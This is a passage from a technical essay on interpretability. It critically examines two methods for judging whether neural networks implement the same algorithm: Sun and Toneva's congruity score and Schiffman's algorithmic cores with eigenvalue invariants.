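The distance between two sets is the largest distance from any member of either set to its nearest member in the other set (or the limit of these distances, if a set is infinite). For {1, 2} and {1, 2, 6}, the distance is 4, because 6 is 4 away from its nearest neighbor in the other set. Two interpretations are approximately equivalent if their distance is below a chosen threshold ε. This relation is not transitive unless ε shrinks to zero, just as two running times can each be within a second of a third without being within a second of each other.

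Nobody can list all the implementations of an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva estimate their overlap with a score they call congruity. The procedure doesn't require anyone to know the interpretations:

1. In each network, find components that don't affect its answers on the task.
2. Change those components in various ways. Each altered network counts as another implementation of whatever the original implements.
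3. Draw two implementations from the first network's set and one from the second's. Record a 1 if the first of them is at least as close to its partner from the same set as to the outsider, and a 0 otherwise.
4. Do the same with the two networks' roles exchanged.
5. Repeat many times, and call the two averages p₁ and p₂. Congruity is 1 − |p₁ + p₂ − 1|.

If the two sets are the same, a partner and an outsider are equally likely to be closer, so the averages p₁ and p₂ are both 1/2 and congruity is 1. If the sets are far apart, the partner is always closer, so both averages are 1 and congruity is 0.

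But a score of 1 doesn't guarantee that the sets are the same. Suppose all the implementations of the first network have identical activations, and those of the second lie at distance 1 from them, each in its own perpendicular direction. Any two of the second network's implementations are then √2 apart, so each is closer to the first network's implementations than to the others in its own set. This gives p₁ = 1, p₂ = 0 and a congruity of 1, although the sets have no member in common.

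### What the bounds establish

Sun and Toneva also prove bounds that relate the distance between interpretations to the difference between two networks' activations. The upper bound adds this difference to the diameter of each interpretation's set of implementations and some error terms. The diameter of a set is the greatest distance between any two of its members. Similar activations are therefore good evidence of similar interpretations only when both sets are small. If an interpretation is so vague that very different networks implement it, the bound is too large to be useful.

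The lower bound is supposed to show that very different activations rule out equivalent interpretations. It takes the difference in activations, subtracts an error for each network and the difference between their outputs, and divides by a measure of how sharply activations respond to changes in a network's mechanisms. But as stated, this bound can never exceed zero. The theory assumes that one linear map can recover each layer's activations from the network's outputs and another can recover the outputs from the activations, both within that network's error. One can therefore go from one network's activations to its outputs, then to the other network's outputs, and then to the other's activations. A lemma in the paper's appendix uses this route to show that the difference in activations is at most the sum of the three quantities that the bound subtracts.

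If the assumption holds exactly, two networks with the same outputs have linearly related activations, even if they use different methods. The theory therefore can't show that activations reveal anything beyond the function a network computes, so the case for congruity has to come from experiments.

### Six ways to recognize a permutation

In the best-controlled experiment, a network sees ten numbers between 1 and 10 and has to decide whether each number appears exactly once. Sun and Toneva devised six methods, four that sort the list first and two that look for duplicates by counting or comparing. For a list of three numbers, four of the methods work like this:

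| Method | [3, 1, 2] | [1, 2, 2] |
|---|---|---|
| Sort, then check that neighbors differ by equal amounts | 1, 1: yes | 1, 0: no |
| Sort downward, add 0, 1, 2, and check that the results are equal | 3, 3, 3: yes | 2, 3, 3: no |
| Sort, then check that odd and even numbers alternate | Odd, even, odd: yes | Odd, even, even: no |
| Replace each number by how many are smaller, then look for repeats | 2, 0, 1: yes | 0, 1, 1: no |

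The researchers wrote each method as a transformer with hand-set weights. They then trained 100 networks of various sizes to match each transformer in both its answers and its responses to interventions. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate.

Congruity was high between networks built for the same method. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting methods. This is good evidence that the score can detect a difference in method that researchers built in. However, the six methods don't compute exactly the same function. The first method in the table would also accept ten copies of the same number, since all the differences would be 0.

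We can't tell from the value 0.43 whether the sorting methods are the same algorithm. Someone who defines the algorithm as "sort, then check" would want a score near 1, but someone who also cares how the check works would want one near 0.

The second experiment used language models and indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. Merullo et al. and Tigges et al. had earlier found one circuit for this task in two GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models of all sizes. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by altering attention heads outside these circuits. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If this is right, researchers could study Pythia-160M and apply the results to Pythia-2.8B, which is over seventeen times larger.

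The scores agree with the earlier circuit studies, but they would also be high within families if congruity detected a shared architecture or training recipe. A more convincing test would include two models from the same family that use different methods. Two pairs from different families also scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva can't fully explain why.

They also applied congruity to two different tasks in GPT-2, predicting the next token and naming a word's part of speech. Congruity was 0.48 over all tokens and higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation. Since the tasks are different functions, congruity here measures something broader than sameness of algorithm, such as shared processing.

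### How the procedure fixes the standard

Congruity still depends on a choice of transformations, because the networks in each sample differ only in the ways that the researchers' interventions allow. If the interventions alter only idle attention heads, the sample contains no network that does the same job with different heads or carries out two steps in the opposite order. Someone who regards those changes as harmless would have to add interventions that make them. Sun and Toneva accept that the level of comparison "depends wholly on the interventions", which therefore play the same role as Yanofsky's list of changes to programs.

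The distance between two networks also depends on which maps are allowed between their activations. Sun and Toneva use linear maps, so a network that stores n and one that stores n² look different even if later layers use the two values to the same effect. Their formal definition is stricter and allows only maps that never lengthen a vector. Under that definition, even doubling a ReLU unit's activation and halving its outgoing weights gives a distance greater than zero, because mapping the original activations to the doubled ones requires stretching.

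Any two functionally equivalent models match under some choice of variables (Theorem E.1), so these choices have to be fixed. But a low congruity then means only that two networks differ under the chosen interventions and distance.

### Searching for what stays the same

Another strategy is to find an invariant and compare its value in the two networks. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looks for invariants in "algorithmic cores". A core is a small subspace of a layer's activations that is sufficient and necessary for a task, meaning that the network can still do the task with only the core and performs at about chance without it.

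To find a core, Schiffman records the layer's activations for many inputs, subtracts their average and puts the results in a matrix H. A second matrix, J, records how sensitive the outputs are to small changes in each activation. The entries of HJᵀ combine how much the activations vary with how much that variation affects the outputs. Schiffman then uses the singular value decomposition to rank the patterns in this product by strength, and the strongest ones determine the core.

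In the earlier example of a dormant pathway, the first unit holds an unused copy of the input, the second is always 0, and the third produces the answer. The core is the direction (1, 0, 1). It leaves out the second unit, which never varies, but includes the first because that unit always has the same value as the third. A core can therefore contain idle copies of the information that the network uses.

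Schiffman first tested the method on three small transformers that predict the next symbol in a random sequence. The sequence moves through four states arranged in a ring. At each step it stays in the same state with probability 0.75 and moves to the next with probability 0.25. Each network had 64 activations per symbol, and the method found a three-dimensional core in each. Accuracy was 74.8% for both the full networks and the cores alone. Without the cores, it fell to between 23.7% and 26.1%, close to the 25% expected by chance.

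The three cores lay in almost perpendicular subspaces, with an overlap of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Schiffman then looked for pairs of directions, one in each core, whose values rise and fall together. Two of the correlations were 0.999 and the third was between 0.93 and 0.96. The paper gives the average as near 0.99. So the cores seem to hold the same information in different coordinates.

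The average correlation is a poor guide here because it would be fairly high even for random subspaces. In a control with twelve networks, random three-dimensional subspaces had correlations of 0.89 and 0.65 in their two best directions. Only the third direction clearly separated them from the cores, with a correlation of 0.16 for random subspaces and 0.95 for cores. Untrained networks reached 0.45.

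### Why eigenvalues survive a change of coordinates

Schiffman next fitted a matrix A to each core so that, if the core's present state is z, its state at the next symbol is about Az. An eigenvalue of A is a number λ for which some nonzero vector v satisfies Av = λv. If λ is 0.5, for example, A halves that vector. A complex eigenvalue corresponds to a rotation combined with stretching or shrinking.

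Now suppose a second network stores the same state in other coordinates, y = Vz, for some invertible matrix V. Its next state is VAz = VAV⁻¹y, so its matrix is VAV⁻¹. If Az = λz, then

(VAV⁻¹)(Vz) = VAz = λ(Vz),

so λ is an eigenvalue of the second matrix too. The same argument in reverse shows that the second matrix has no others. For example, let A halve the first coordinate and quarter the second, and let V add the second coordinate to the first:

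| Matrix | First row | Second row | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.25 | 0.5 and 0.25 |
| VAV⁻¹ | 0.5, −0.25 | 0, 0.25 | 0.5 and 0.25 |

In the experiment, the true eigenvalues are 0.75 + 0.25i, 0.75 − 0.25i and 0.50, excluding the eigenvalue 1 that every such random process has. All three cores matched the complex pair to two decimal places, and gave 0.51, 0.49 and 0.48 for the third eigenvalue.

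If two cores have different eigenvalues, no invertible linear map can turn one core's behavior into the other's. Barring measurement error, the cores are therefore different algorithms if only linear maps are allowed, but they may be the same if nonlinear maps are allowed too. Suppose one program stores a positive number and halves it at each step, while another stores the square of that number and divides it by four at each step. Their eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0.25, but squaring is invertible on positive numbers and turns the first program into the second.

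Two matrices can have the same eigenvalues without being related by a change of coordinates. A matrix that halves both coordinates has the eigenvalue 0.5 twice, and so does the matrix with rows (0.5, 1) and (0, 0.5). But no change of coordinates turns the first into the second, because V and V⁻¹ cancel and leave the first unchanged. This can't happen when all of a matrix's eigenvalues are different, as they are in the experiment with random sequences.

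A more serious problem with that experiment is that the eigenvalues don't identify the method of prediction, although they do show that the cores hold the state of the random process. Any subspace that records the current symbol, with a separate position for each of the four, will follow the sequence from one symbol to the next. The best linear prediction of the subspace's next state then has the sequence's own eigenvalues, whatever the network does with the symbol afterward. A network could work out the probabilities of the next symbol or look them up in a table, and the eigenvalues would be the same.

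### Cores for clock arithmetic

Schiffman also trained three transformers to add numbers modulo 53. The networks first memorized their training examples. After about 800 passes through the data, they suddenly began to get new sums right, and compact cores appeared. Schiffman averaged the core's activations for each answer and fitted a matrix that turns the average for one answer into the average for the next. The matrix's eigenvalues now lay on the circle of radius 1, which means adding 1 to the answer rotates the core's state.

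All three networks had such rotations, but at different angles. Under the linear standard, the different eigenvalues make them three different algorithms. Schiffman nevertheless treats them as one mechanism, which requires a looser invariant, such as "all the main eigenvalues describe rotations".

The linear standard looks stranger after further training, because it implies that a network changes its algorithm long after it has learned to add perfectly. The networks were trained with weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. As this training continued, the cores grew from about 15 to 50 dimensions, and the number of different rotations approached the maximum of 26. When Schiffman switched weight decay off, the cores stayed compact. No invertible linear map connects a space of 15 dimensions with one of 50, so the linear standard counts the earlier and later cores as different algorithms.

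The looser invariant has the opposite fault, because it can match for networks that use different algorithms. A table of stored sums, for example, can give each of the 53 possible answers its own unit. Moving to the next answer shifts the active unit by one place, and 53 shifts return it to the start. The matrix for this shift has exactly the 26 possible rotations, even though the table finds sums without rotating anything. The matrix describes only how a network arranges its answers, so it can't separate the Clock from the Pizza either.

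### Cores in six language models

Schiffman then looked for cores in three GPT-2 models, Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5, which have between 124 million and 32 billion parameters. The first task was to choose between singular and plural verbs, and in each model a single direction in the activations was enough for this task. A score of 1 means that the model always favored plural verbs more after plural subjects than after singular ones, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means complete reversal. The models scored at least 0.91 with only the core, at most 0.25 without it, and at most 0.10 with its sign reversed. For example, after "The key next to the cabinets", reversing the core lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75.

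When the models read the same sentences, their positions along this direction correlated strongly, at 0.92 to 0.97 among the GPT-2 models and 0.62 to 0.94 between families. This is weak evidence for a shared algorithm, because the correlation may largely reflect that the models prefer the same verbs. The cores lie at least seven-eighths of the way through each model, after it has found the subject and worked out whether it is singular or plural. In two models they lie at the very end, where the position along the direction nearly determines the choice of verb.

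In the second task, indirect object identification, Schiffman compared a step of the computation across models. One core lay at the second mention of the giver's name and another at the final word. Together they had 16 to 143 dimensions. In new sentences, reversing either core made the models choose the wrong name, and removing both brought their performance near chance. For each model, Schiffman fitted a linear map that predicts the state of the later core from the earlier one. When an intervention changed the earlier core, a model's own map predicted on average 77% of the resulting change in the later one. A map taken from another model predicted 60%, but about 0% when Schiffman shuffled the data used to align the two models.

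The transfer is better evidence of a common method than the verb result, because it concerns how one internal state affects another. It is still approximate, and a linear map between two points doesn't show what the layers between them do. The transfer result also groups GPT-2 with models from three other families, whereas Sun and Toneva separated GPT-2 from Pythia on the same task. Schiffman didn't test Pythia, so the findings don't conflict directly. They could differ even for the same pair of models, because congruity compares activations much more broadly than Schiffman does, who compares only the small parts that carry the name.
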